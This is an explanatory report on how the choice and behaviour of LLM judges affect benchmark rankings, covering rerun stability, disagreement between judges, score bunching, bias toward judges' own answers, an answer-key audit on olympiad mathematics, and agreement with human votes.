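AutoBench's report on the run (2025) suggests that weaker judges miss some of the subtleties in stronger models' answers. Removing the weakest judges moved the best models' results slightly closer to those of other benchmarks. The report still expresses doubt that even much stronger judges would close the gap between GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

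## What happens when the same answers are judged again

Researchers can isolate the judge's effect on a ranking by storing one set of answers and having the same judge, or a different one, score them again. Because the answers are identical, any change in the ranking must come from the judging. A leaderboard's public record rarely isolates this effect.

Having a different judge evaluate the same answers shows whether a ranking depends on the judge, but not which ranking is right. If one judge puts model A above model B and another puts B above A, the verdicts alone can't show which model is better.

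### Ten runs of the same judge

*Pinned and Still Unstable* used the benchmarks MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2.0 and the first version of Arena-Hard. Ten contestants from the Gemini, Claude, Llama and Qwen families wrote answers once. Four judges then scored those answers ten times each, with randomness set to zero. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though Sonnet 4.6 did not finish AlpacaEval. Some contestants were stronger than some judges. For example, Haiku 4.5 judged Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic positions as the better model.

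Two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave different verdicts on about 5% of comparisons. On Arena-Hard, the verdict changed at least once in ten runs for only 12.5% of comparisons. Among these, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. That rate would be 20% if one run in ten had differed from the rest and 47% if the runs had split seven to three, so many of these comparisons were close to evenly split.

The next table shows how often two runs of the same judge differed. The last two columns give the share of run pairs in which the set of models in Arena-Hard's top three or top five changed.

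| Judge | Verdicts changed, Arena-Hard | Verdicts changed, AlpacaEval | Top three changed | Top five changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0% | 36–56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% | 51–62% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | – | 0% | 53% |

The ranges reflect different ways of breaking exact ties. Each judge kept the same model in first place in all ten runs.

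Haiku almost never changed a verdict, yet its top five changed in more than a third of run pairs. The fifth and sixth models were so close that one or two changed verdicts were enough to swap them, and they tied exactly in three of the ten runs. The stability of a ranking depends on the gaps between models as well as the consistency of the judge.

Verdicts that change between runs have little effect on a win rate because the changes partly cancel out. If 5% of verdicts change from one run to the next, rerunning the judge on 500 prompts gives a win rate a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. This can reverse the order of two models less than a point apart but is very unlikely to reverse two that are five points apart. On AlpacaEval, Llama 3.3 70B had a win rate of 39.3% and Llama 4 Maverick had 39.6%, and Gemini ranked Llama 3.3 70B higher in four runs and lower in the other six.

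### Wavering judges or too few prompts

Although Gemini's ranking was stable, a paired test found no statistically significant difference between most neighbouring models on Arena-Hard. To find out why, *Pinned and Still Unstable* repeated the test in two other ways. One version averaged each judge's ten runs, which removed most of the variation between runs and left mainly the uncertainty from having a limited set of prompts. The other kept the prompts fixed and drew one run at random for each prompt, so that only the variation between runs remained. The table shows how many of the nine neighbouring pairs on Arena-Hard were statistically indistinguishable.

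| Judge | Limited prompts only | Wavering only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

A judge's inconsistent verdicts can by themselves make three or four pairs indistinguishable, but nearly all of those pairs are already indistinguishable because the number of prompts is limited. The inconsistency adds one pair for Sonnet 4.5 and none for the others. A perfectly consistent judge would still leave five to seven of the nine pairs indistinguishable. On AlpacaEval, which has 805 prompts instead of 500, only two to four pairs were indistinguishable.

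Adding prompts to a leaderboard of this kind would do more to separate neighbouring models than running the same judge again. The counts apply only to these ten models, and a set closer in quality would produce more unresolved pairs.

### Replacing the judge

The ranking changed more when a different judge scored the answers than when the same judge scored them again. On Arena-Hard, rankings from two runs of the same judge had an average Kendall correlation of 0.90 to 0.98. The next table gives the correlations between different judges.

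| Judges compared | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | – |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | – |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | – |

Ten contestants form 45 pairs. A correlation of 0.87 means the judges ordered three pairs differently, and 0.42 means they ordered 13 differently. Most of the disagreements were in the middle of the table, not at the top.

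*Pinned and Still Unstable* also tested 15 orderings that one might expect to hold, such as a developer's flagship model beating its budget model. Most were based on developers' own product tiers, model generations or public leaderboards. With Gemini as the judge, 12 of the 15 held in all ten runs. Only eight held in every run with every judge.

This standard is strict because one contrary run out of ten counts as a failure. If the expected winner only has to win most of each judge's runs, ten orderings pass. The expectations could also be wrong. Every judge that finished AlpacaEval preferred Qwen3-Next 80B to the larger Qwen3 235B, and the result held after correcting for answer length.

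Two of the failures involve strong contestants. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself above Qwen3 235B in all ten of its runs as the Arena-Hard judge, but each Claude judge ranked Gemini below Qwen3 in all ten runs. Gemini may have favoured its own answers.

The other failure concerns Claude Opus 4.5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.1. Gemini always preferred the newer model, Haiku preferred each model in five runs, and each Sonnet judge preferred the older one in six. Haiku may have split evenly because it cannot tell two stronger models apart, or because the two models were close on these prompts, in which case a better judge's verdicts would vary too.

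A limit of 2,048 tokens cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers, by a conservative count. Judges may differ in how harshly they treat unfinished answers, which may explain some of their disagreement on this benchmark. The limit barely affected AlpacaEval, where the judges agreed much more closely. However, there is no AlpacaEval result for Sonnet 4.6, the judge in the two lowest Arena-Hard correlations.

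All four judges also ran on Google's cloud platform, so the experiment can't separate instability in the models from instability in the computers serving them. The tests did not turn off caching, so stored responses may have hidden some of the inconsistency. Gemini's reasoning budget was set to 128 tokens, the smallest the platform permits, and it might behave differently with more. The anchor's answer always came first, so any preference for one position would not have averaged out.

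### How much a new judge changes the order

Results in other experiments range from almost no change to a nearly unrelated ranking. *Omni2Web* (2026), a benchmark for building websites from audio and video, re-judged 300 examples from six models. The order stayed the same when DeepSeek V4 Pro replaced the original judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, one of the 15 pairs of models switched places (a Kendall correlation of 0.867). All three judges ranked the same model first, although GPT-5.5's scores differed from Gemini's by about five points on average.

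*Omni-Persona* (2026), which tests personalised answers, had a similar result with 11 models. A stronger judge changed the scores more than it changed the main ranking. That ranking was partly protected because a keyword rule scored the unanswerable questions, whichever judge was used. A ranking based on the answerable questions was more sensitive to the choice of judge.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) found much larger changes. Five judges compared the same answers from nine models in 4,000 contests from Chatbot Arena. The Kendall correlation between each judge's ranking and the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite tied for the highest correlation, each reversing two of the 36 model pairs. GPT-6 Luna had the lowest, reversing 15. Luna and Haiku must therefore have ordered at least 13 pairs differently.

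How closely matched the contestants were probably explains some of this variation between experiments. The type of task may matter too, since less depends on the judge's own preferences when it has a precise list of requirements. None of these experiments varied the two factors separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

### When only some judges bunch the scores

A new judge can also change how far apart the scores are. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, the ten contestants' average MT-Bench score was 9.58 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, 8.33 with Sonnet 4.5, 7.90 with Haiku 4.5 and 7.64 with Sonnet 4.6. With an average of 9.58, even a perfect contestant could score only 0.42 points above the mean. The other judges gave the same answers lower scores, which left much more room at the top, so the shortage of room came from Gemini's marking.

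*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer test of weak judges. Five models of very different strength answered the MT-Bench questions, then marked all the answers, including their own. Each column in the table shows one judge's average marks.

| Contestant | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 |
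| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 |

With the small Qwen model as the judge, the best and worst contestants were only 0.15 points apart. The three strongest judges spread the same contestants over 2.6 to 2.7 points. Qwen's marks levelled off at about 8, so they bunched well below the top of the scale.

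Qwen's marks for the other four contestants also spanned only 0.15 points, while Sonnet 4.6's marks for the same four spanned 1.42, so Qwen's generous mark for itself does not explain the result. This is strong evidence that a weak judge can hide large differences among models better than itself.

Stronger judges did not settle the order at the top. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each came first with at least one judge. When judging, Sonnet 4.6 scored the three within 0.19 points of each other, little more than the margin of error on a single score. GPT-5.2's scores for them spanned 0.76 points, but it ranked itself first. The three may be nearly equal on these questions, so their close scores alone do not show a ceiling effect.

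Zhu and colleagues found that differences between judges accounted for over 94% of the uncertainty in an MT-Bench score given by one randomly chosen judge. Adding questions cannot average out these differences. But the figure includes differences in how leniently judges score all models, which don't affect the ranking. A judge can change the ranking by favouring some models over others, as GPT-5.2 favoured itself.

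The order was steadier on MindEval, a test with 50 simulated mental health conversations. Four of the five judges, all except Qwen, produced the same ranking. Zhu and colleagues suggest that MindEval's specific marking criteria may leave less room for judges to favour their own style.

Bunched marks may also be wrong. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, two Qwen3 judges gave many marks near 10 to solutions of research-level mathematics problems, although the instructions reserved a 10 for a complete and rigorous solution. Reviewers had chosen the AI-written solutions so that five out of nine for each problem were wrong.

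Each judge marked every solution 64 times, and the researchers averaged the marks. Qwen3 235B bunched its marks more closely than GPT-OSS 120B, but its averages placed correct solutions above wrong ones almost as often, about 69% of the time compared with 71%, counting ties as half. Averaging many whole-number marks can reveal small differences that a single mark hides. A leaderboard that uses one mark per answer would probably have many more ties with Qwen as the judge.

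Changing the instructions mattered much less than changing the judge. When the researchers told the GPT-OSS judges to mark on a scale from 0 to 7, or to decide only whether each solution was correct, the order of the solutions hardly changed, with Spearman correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between the rankings. They did not repeat this check with the Qwen judges, whose marks might have spread out under different instructions.

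### Which judge upgrades improved accuracy

Leaderboard organisers often replace a judge because a newer or larger model seems likely to be more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested this on answers that people had already labelled. They compared Qwen3 judges of four sizes, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and four releases of MiniMax judges, from M2 to M2.7.

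| Test set | Examples | Accuracy of Qwen3 1.7B | Accuracy of Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, comparisons designed to mislead judges | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| PandaLM, general comparisons | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Chatbot Arena, users' votes | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| Judge's Verdict, technical answers marked singly | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% |

The largest judge was clearly better than the smallest on LLMBar and somewhat better on Chatbot Arena. On the other two sets it scored slightly lower, but those differences could be due to chance.

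Yang and colleagues then tested each step from one judge to the next on the three sets of comparisons, for a total of 18 tests. After correcting for the number of tests, only the step from 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters improved accuracy significantly, and it did so on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. That step raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7%. No MiniMax release changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points, and none of those changes was significant.

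The later steps may still have brought small improvements. Qwen3 gained another six points on LLMBar between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters. The tests compared one step at a time, and 419 examples are too few to confirm a gain of two or three points. The results show that a newer version number is weak evidence of a better judge, but they don't rule out that upgrades can help.

The best judge also varied between test sets. GLM-5.1 led on LLMBar and Judge's Verdict, MiniMax M2.7 on PandaLM, and MiMo V2 Pro on Chatbot Arena. An organiser who chooses a judge for its accuracy on one kind of task therefore might not get the best judge for another.

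More accurate judges were less sensitive to the order of the answers, but it still affected them. On LLMBar, swapping the two answers changed 32% of the verdicts from Qwen3 1.7B and 12 to 15% of those from the MiniMax models.

Two judges with the same accuracy can rank models differently, so upgrading a judge can reorder a leaderboard even if the judge's overall accuracy doesn't change. Suppose two judges each get 80 of the same 100 comparisons right. They never disagree if they make the same 20 mistakes, but they disagree on 40 comparisons if none of their mistakes overlap, and those mistakes may favour different models.

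### Does agreement show that the judges are right?

A judge can give nearly identical verdicts every time and still be biased, because a fixed preference for one position is as repeatable as good judgement. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured repeat reliability and position bias on MT-Bench. Qwen3 8B had a repeat reliability of 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts every time. Every pair appeared in both orders, but the rate at which Qwen3 8B chose the first answer was 19 percentage points away from an even split. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and was 12.5 points away.

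Agreement between different judges seems more convincing, since they are less likely to share a habit. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) measured this agreement for 32 contestants on 100 writing tasks, with Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 as judges. The judges' rankings of contestants by average score had a Spearman correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual answers had a Pearson correlation of only 0.72.

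Averages agree better because many of the differences on single answers cancel out. The contestants also ranged from models without instruction training, which scored as low as 1.22 out of 10, to DeepSeek-R1, which scored 7.77. Judges can easily agree on the order of such unequal models, so the 0.99 is very little evidence that they would agree on the order of second to fifth place, where scores ranged from 6.62 to 6.83.

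The judges also agreed less about better models' answers. Across all 32 contestants, the Spearman correlation between a contestant's quality and the judges' agreement about its answers was −0.51. The table shows some examples, where "Base" marks a model without instruction training and "Thinking" marks one trained to reason before answering.

| Contestant | Average score | Agreement on single answers |
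|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (Thinking) | 7.77 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 235B (Thinking) | 6.83 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 32B (Thinking) | 6.72 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 14B (Base) | 4.48 | 0.87 |
| Llama 4 Scout (Base) | 2.04 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Base) | 1.22 | 0.60 |

One exception to the trend is Llama 3.1 8B. It had both the lowest score and the lowest agreement, because its answers were so incoherent that the judges disagreed about how heavily to penalise them.

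Some of the decline may be statistical, because the correlation between judges' scores falls when the answers are closer in quality, even if the judges are just as careful. Suppose the quality of the answers has a variance of 4 and each judge adds random error with a variance of 1. Two judges' scores then correlate at 4/5, or 0.80. If a better model writes answers of more consistent quality, and the variance in quality falls to 1, the same judges' scores correlate at 1/2, or 0.50.

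Song and colleagues argue instead that judges often agree because they reward the same surface features, such as fluent writing and professional formatting. In one task, a model wrote an investor pitch for an education company in China. The plan relied on for-profit school tutoring, which the government had banned in 2021. Gemini gave the pitch 9.9 and Claude gave it 9.3. When the judges first had to write down relevant knowledge and their own marking criteria, Claude lowered its score to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini still gave 9.9.

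The example shows that two judges can make the same serious oversight, but not how often this happens. The study had no expert scores to show which verdicts were right. Its new procedure also changed two things at once, by having each judge recall relevant knowledge and write its own criteria.

In a further test, the average correlation between judges on answers from two strong models was about 0.24 when each judge wrote its own criteria. It rose to about 0.62 when the judges filled in their own criteria under five shared headings, such as style and structure. Much of the agreement between judges may therefore come from giving them the same marking scheme, which is a reason for caution when several judges on a leaderboard receive identical instructions.

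Human votes provide an outside check, although a single vote may reflect an unusual taste. Han and Kim cite an analysis by Arena in which 12 judges compared the same answers. Even when all 12 chose the same winner, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. In Han and Kim's own data, three low-cost judges all disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of the contests where each judge picked a winner. If the judges had disagreed with the voter independently of one another, all three would have done so in only 3.5% of these contests. Either shared bias among the judges or unusual votes by people would produce this pattern.

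Combining many votes for each pair of models reduces the effect of odd votes. Of the 23 pairs that human voters clearly separated, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each matched the human result on 22, and both got the same pair wrong. Comparing the two judges therefore revealed no mistakes. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear result on 14 pairs and matched the voters on only seven. Haiku and Luna agreed on eight pairs and were right on seven of them, but this left the other 15 pairs without an answer. Without the human votes, a researcher would see that two judges from different companies agreed, but could not tell whether comparing them had caught any errors.

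## What audits against known answers show

When two judges disagree about an answer, it takes an outside check to tell which is right. Competition mathematics provides one, because most problems have a single correct answer. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) used such problems to test two judges on answers from five leading models.

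### How the audit worked

The problems came from *Omni-MATH* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024), a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems with reference answers. The judge decides whether the contestant's final answer matches the reference. Fixed rules are poor at matching answers because the same answer can be written in many forms.

A mathematician on Ballon's team read every problem twice and corrected 647 of them. The team also set aside 247 that nobody could solve from the text or grade against one exact answer. Of these, 115 required a proof, 61 included an image, 54 required an estimate, and 25 were unusable for other reasons. Some problems fell into more than one group.

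Such problems can create a ceiling of their own. For 28 of the image problems, GPT-5 correctly replied that information was missing, but one judge marked all 28 replies wrong and the other marked 27 wrong. If a judge rejected every answer to the 247 problems, a contestant that solved all the others would score 94.4%.

Five contestants answered the remaining 4,181 problems, and two judges marked their answers using the reference answers. The judges were GPT-5 mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5, and Omni-Judge, which the Omni-MATH team built for its benchmark. According to the model card, *Omni-Judge*, the team trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 17,618 of GPT-4o's verdicts.

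### One erased gap and a changed order

| Contestant | Score from GPT-5 mini | 95% interval | Score from Omni-Judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.93 | 88.98–90.81 | 83.43 | 82.29–84.53 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.87 | 85.81–87.86 | 86.99 | 86.00–88.03 |
| GPT-5 | 84.53 | 83.40–85.59 | 83.47 | 82.35–84.60 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 82.95 | 81.78–84.06 | 77.45 | 76.16–78.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.29 | 78.03–80.49 | 74.93 | 73.65–76.28 |

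With GPT-5 mini as the judge, Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5 by 5.4 points. With Omni-Judge, the two are level, and Kimi K2 Thinking moves from 3.1 points behind Gemini to 3.6 points ahead.

The gap between first and last place is 10.6 points with GPT-5 mini as judge and 12.1 with Omni-Judge, so Omni-Judge did not compress the field as a whole. Some gaps grew, such as GPT-5's lead over DeepSeek, which rose from 1.6 points to 6.0. But the range among the top three, which are the same models under both judges, shrank from 5.4 points to 3.6.

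Separability would not have revealed the problem either. The intervals do not overlap for nine of the ten pairs under GPT-5 mini and eight under Omni-Judge. Someone who saw only Omni-Judge's scores would find a clear winner and little sign of a problem.

The choice of judge mattered less in *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), where contestants tried to solve hard mathematics problems by asking a judge questions. Gemini 3 Flash beat two other contestants with every judge tested, although its accuracy ranged from 59.6% to 69.2%.

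### Which judge was right

The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers. Two mathematicians reviewed 100 of these and found a faulty problem or reference answer in 14. With those excluded, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements, which fits 81 of 84 cases.

Most of its errors came from misjudging whether two answers were equivalent. In one case the answers differed only in how far a fraction had been simplified. A harder case involved these two formulas:

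- n(n + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number
- the sum, for i from 1 to n, of the smaller of n + 1 − i and 2i − 1

Both give 7 when n is 4, and the mathematicians proved that they are always equal. GPT-5 mini recognised this and Omni-Judge did not.

The 96.4% figure covers only the answers on which the judges disagreed, and they agreed on 92% of GPT-5's answers. If the sample is typical, Omni-Judge misjudged about 270 of the 4,181 answers, or 6.5%. Any answers that both judges got wrong would raise that total, but the mathematicians did not review answers on which the judges agreed.

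Omni-Judge's errors also went in both directions. Most of them cancelled out, so GPT-5's two scores differ by only 1.1 points, or about 44 answers. Given that gap and 338 disagreements, Omni-Judge rejected about 191 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted and accepted about 147 that GPT-5 mini rejected.

Gemini lost 6.5 points under Omni-Judge, so the errors in grading its answers did not cancel out. It is unclear why Gemini lost so much more than GPT-5, because the mathematicians reviewed only GPT-5's answers on the clean problems. On the 247 problems set aside, they reviewed all five contestants' answers. In 176 disagreements there between Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini, Omni-Judge was wrong 64.8% of the time and GPT-5 mini 6.8%. Many of the remaining disagreements were too ambiguous to settle.

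Gemini's lead over GPT-5 is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain. GPT-5 mini was right in nearly all the disagreements that the mathematicians could settle, and if it favoured its own developer's models, that would have helped GPT-5.

### Does the judge have to be as strong as the contestants?

The study's scores show that a poor judge can hide a real difference between models well before any of them reaches 100%. The study's title suggests that a benchmark stops working once the models become smarter than the judge, but the scores give less support to the idea that the judge's strength relative to the models is what matters.

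GPT-5 mini is a smaller version of one of the contestants, yet it was wrong in only about three of the 84 valid disagreements. In the original tests by Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 30.5% of the Omni-MATH problems, while the best contestant, o1-mini, solved 60.5%. As a judge, GPT-4o still matched human verdicts 98% of the time, compared with 86% for Omni-Judge. A judge with an answer key has to recognise equivalent answers, which is usually much easier than solving the problem.

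The stronger contestants did not consistently lose more points under Omni-Judge either. Kimi K2 Thinking ranked second under GPT-5 mini and lost none, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked last and lost 4.4. Omni-Judge's accuracy already varied between contestants in 2024. According to its model card, it agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of o1-mini's answers but on 82% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, which solved only 24% of the problems.

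For every contestant, the gap between the two judges' scores was largest on the hardest quarter of the problems. One possible reason is that harder problems have more complicated answers, which are harder to compare even with the key.

The settings may also have hurt Omni-Judge. Ballon and colleagues limited its output to 300 tokens and its context, the text it can handle at once, to 4,096 tokens. The output limit was probably harmless, since Omni-Judge's developers use the same limit in their example code and could read a verdict from 99.9% of its replies in their own tests. *SLMJury* (2026) also found that 8 of 13 small judges were more accurate on mathematics when limited to 10 tokens than when allowed 8,192.

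The context limit is a bigger concern, because a long solution might not fit. This was rarely a problem with GPT-5's solutions, since the mathematicians traced only two of Omni-Judge's errors to extracting the wrong final answer, but it may have affected models that wrote longer solutions.

Omni-Judge was also out of date, since it had been trained on the answers of 2024 models. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On olympiad-style mathematics, every judge was less accurate on the stronger models' answers. Training on the stronger models' answers instead raised accuracy by up to 7.6 points.

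The gains were small, however, for judges trained only to imitate another model's correct verdicts, the method closest to Omni-Judge's. Those judges also compared two answers without an answer key, so the results only roughly indicate how much newer training data would have helped Omni-Judge.

The audit tested only two judges, and only on matching answers to a key. Arena-Hard and similar leaderboards give the judge no key, so GPT-5 mini's good performance in the audit is little evidence of how well it would judge open-ended answers.

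### When the judge's own answers serve as the key

A judge's own ability matters much more when it has no reference answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied an extreme case, in which a contestant's answer counts as correct only if it matches the judge's. The study used multiple-choice questions with known answers, including a set of 14,042 that 71 models answered.

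The judges underrated models more accurate than themselves and overrated less accurate ones. A model that answered everything correctly would score no higher than the judge's own accuracy. Less accurate models gain because models tend to make the same mistakes. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

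In this invented example, the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly:

| | Stronger contestant | Weaker contestant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90 | 70 |
| Correct answers that match the judge's | 78 | 64 |
| Questions that contestant and judge both get wrong | 8 | 14 |
| Wrong answers that match the judge's (60%) | 4.8 | 8.4 |
| Score from the judge | 82.8 | 72.4 |

The judge shrinks a 20-point gap to 10.4 points. The stronger contestant gets no credit for the 12 questions it answered correctly but the judge did not.

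This is a true ceiling set by the judge's ability. It only partly applies to judges that solve the problem first, such as Arena-Hard's, because they can still revise their answers after reading the contestant's reasoning.

### Judges favour generally stronger models

Judges that read full solutions without an answer key can have the opposite bias. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave judges two solutions to a mathematics problem and asked whether both, one or neither was correct. The problems ranged from school arithmetic to competition level. The eight models tested ranged from Gemma 2 2B to Qwen 2.5 72B and served as both contestants and judges.

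When exactly one solution was correct, the best judges picked it about 66 to 80% of the time, depending on the problem set. Their accuracy depended heavily on which contestant had written it. Llama 3.1 70B, as a judge, sometimes approached 100% accuracy when the correct solution came from a much stronger contestant, but judges were often right less than 20% of the time when it came from the weaker one.

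Stephan and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincingly and that judges respond partly to the writing. Simple statistical programs predicted 70 to 75% of the judges' verdicts from word choice or grammatical patterns alone. This does not prove that the judges relied on style, because correct and incorrect solutions may differ in wording.

### How wrong verdicts can produce the right ranking

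The judges often failed when the weaker model was right, but they ranked models well. The large judges consistently chose more answers from the better of two models, and judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters did so for over 90% of pairs.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose model A alone solves 30 problems and model B alone solves 10. The judge picks the correct solution 90% of the time when it is A's, but only 20% when it is B's.

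| | Judge picks A | Judge picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A is correct (30 problems) | 27 | 3 |
| Only B is correct (10 problems) | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 35 | 5 |

The judge correctly ranks A first but exaggerates A's lead, which should be 30 to 10. It is right on 29 of the 40 problems, one fewer than if it had ignored the solutions and always picked A.

A ranking that matches the true order is weak evidence that a judge can check answers, because a bias towards stronger models can produce the same order. The bias helps as long as the more accurate model also writes more convincingly, which is usually true of models of very different sizes but less certain for the leaders. If the slightly worse of two leading models writes more convincingly, the same bias can put it first.

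### Later tests

The results from Stephan and colleagues have another possible explanation. Problems that the weaker model solves but the stronger one gets wrong are unusual, and they may be misleading in a way that also affects the judge. The judge would then fail because of the problem, regardless of which model wrote the solutions.

The 2025 experiments by Zhou and colleagues make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. To measure how often judges caught wrong solutions, they used only problems that every contestant had got wrong at least once, so all contestants were compared on the same problems. Judges still missed a far larger share of the stronger models' errors than of the weaker models' errors. The pattern held for judges trained to reason at length, for the much larger Qwen3 235B, and with different instructions.

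A better judge helped less as the models being judged improved. When those models were strong, GPT-4o filtered out wrong mathematics solutions only slightly better than the small Qwen2.5 7B did, because both missed most of the errors.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) took both answers in each pair from the same model, so that the judge could not use a model's general strength as a clue. GPT-4o wrote 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, on subjects including mathematics and coding. When GPT-4o then judged these pairs, it picked the correct answer in 50.9% of them with simple instructions and 56.6% with the instructions from Arena-Hard.

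Tan and colleagues describe the lower figure as no better than guessing, but a judge that guessed afresh each time would score only 25%, because they counted a judge as wrong if its verdict changed when the answers swapped places. Newer reasoning models did much better, and o3-mini reached 80.9% at its highest reasoning setting.

For four models, Tan and colleagues also compared judging with solving the same problems. Overall accuracy was similar, but it differed by subject:

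| Model | Solving, mathematics | Judging, mathematics | Solving, coding | Judging, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63.3% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

All four were better at judging mathematics than at solving it, and worse at judging code than at writing it.

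A weaker judge can also do better than a stronger one at judging the stronger model's answers. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the answer pairs, GPT-4o judged 53.9% correctly and Claude only 44.8%, although Claude was the better judge of GPT-4o's pairs. Tan and colleagues kept only questions that the model writing the answers sometimes got wrong, so each set was especially hard for that model.

More recent evidence suggests that a good judge can remain useful for at least a short time after stronger models appear. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used the three strongest models of one half-year as judges to help predict the performance of models released in the next. Prediction errors across 16 newer models were similar for all three judges. Switching judges changed a task's mean squared error by a median of 0.30, compared with a gap of 0.78 between pairwise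 comparison and scoring answers singly.

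## Do AI judges agree with people about closely matched models?

Leaderboard organisers can check a judge against an answer key only when answers are clearly right or wrong. For open-ended tasks, they usually compare their ranking with Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes, and most report a close match. But that comparison covers all the models at once, and judges and people easily agree that a leading model beats a weak one. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, tested whether the rankings also match for models with similar scores.

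### From all pairs to close pairs

Kendall's correlation normally counts every pair of models. Xu, Gaur and colleagues kept only the pairs whose leaderboard scores differed by less than a set margin, a method they took from research on automatic scoring of summaries. They set the margin at the improvement that recent papers typically report, which is 2 points on most leaderboards and 0.5 on MT-Bench's ten-point scale. The last column below shows the share of pairs that the leaderboard and the voters put in the same order, calculated from the close-pair correlation and leaving ties aside.

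| Leaderboard | All pairs | Margin | Close pairs | Close pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.869 | 2 | 0.196 | 60% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.815 | 2 | 0.319 | 66% |
| AlpacaEval 1 | 0.583 | 2 | −0.140 | 43% |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 2 | 0.207 | 60% |
| MT-Bench | 0.788 | 0.5 | 0.349 | 67% |
| MixEval | 0.808 | 2 | 0.384 | 69% |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 2 | 0.076 | 54% |

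When one model leads another by less than 2 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval, human voters prefer the same model only about 60% of the time, compared with 93% across all pairs. Researchers often rely on such small leads. Xu, Gaur and colleagues report that more than 90% of recent papers on preference optimisation, which trains models on comparisons between answers, give results only from AlpacaEval.

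Agreement increases as the margin between models widens. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, the correlation is 0.517 for pairs less than 5 points apart and 0.730 for pairs less than 10 points apart. The figures for very narrow margins are erratic. For example, MixEval-Hard's correlation is −1.0 for pairs less than 0.3 points apart, probably because there are only a few such pairs.

### How well a perfect judge would do

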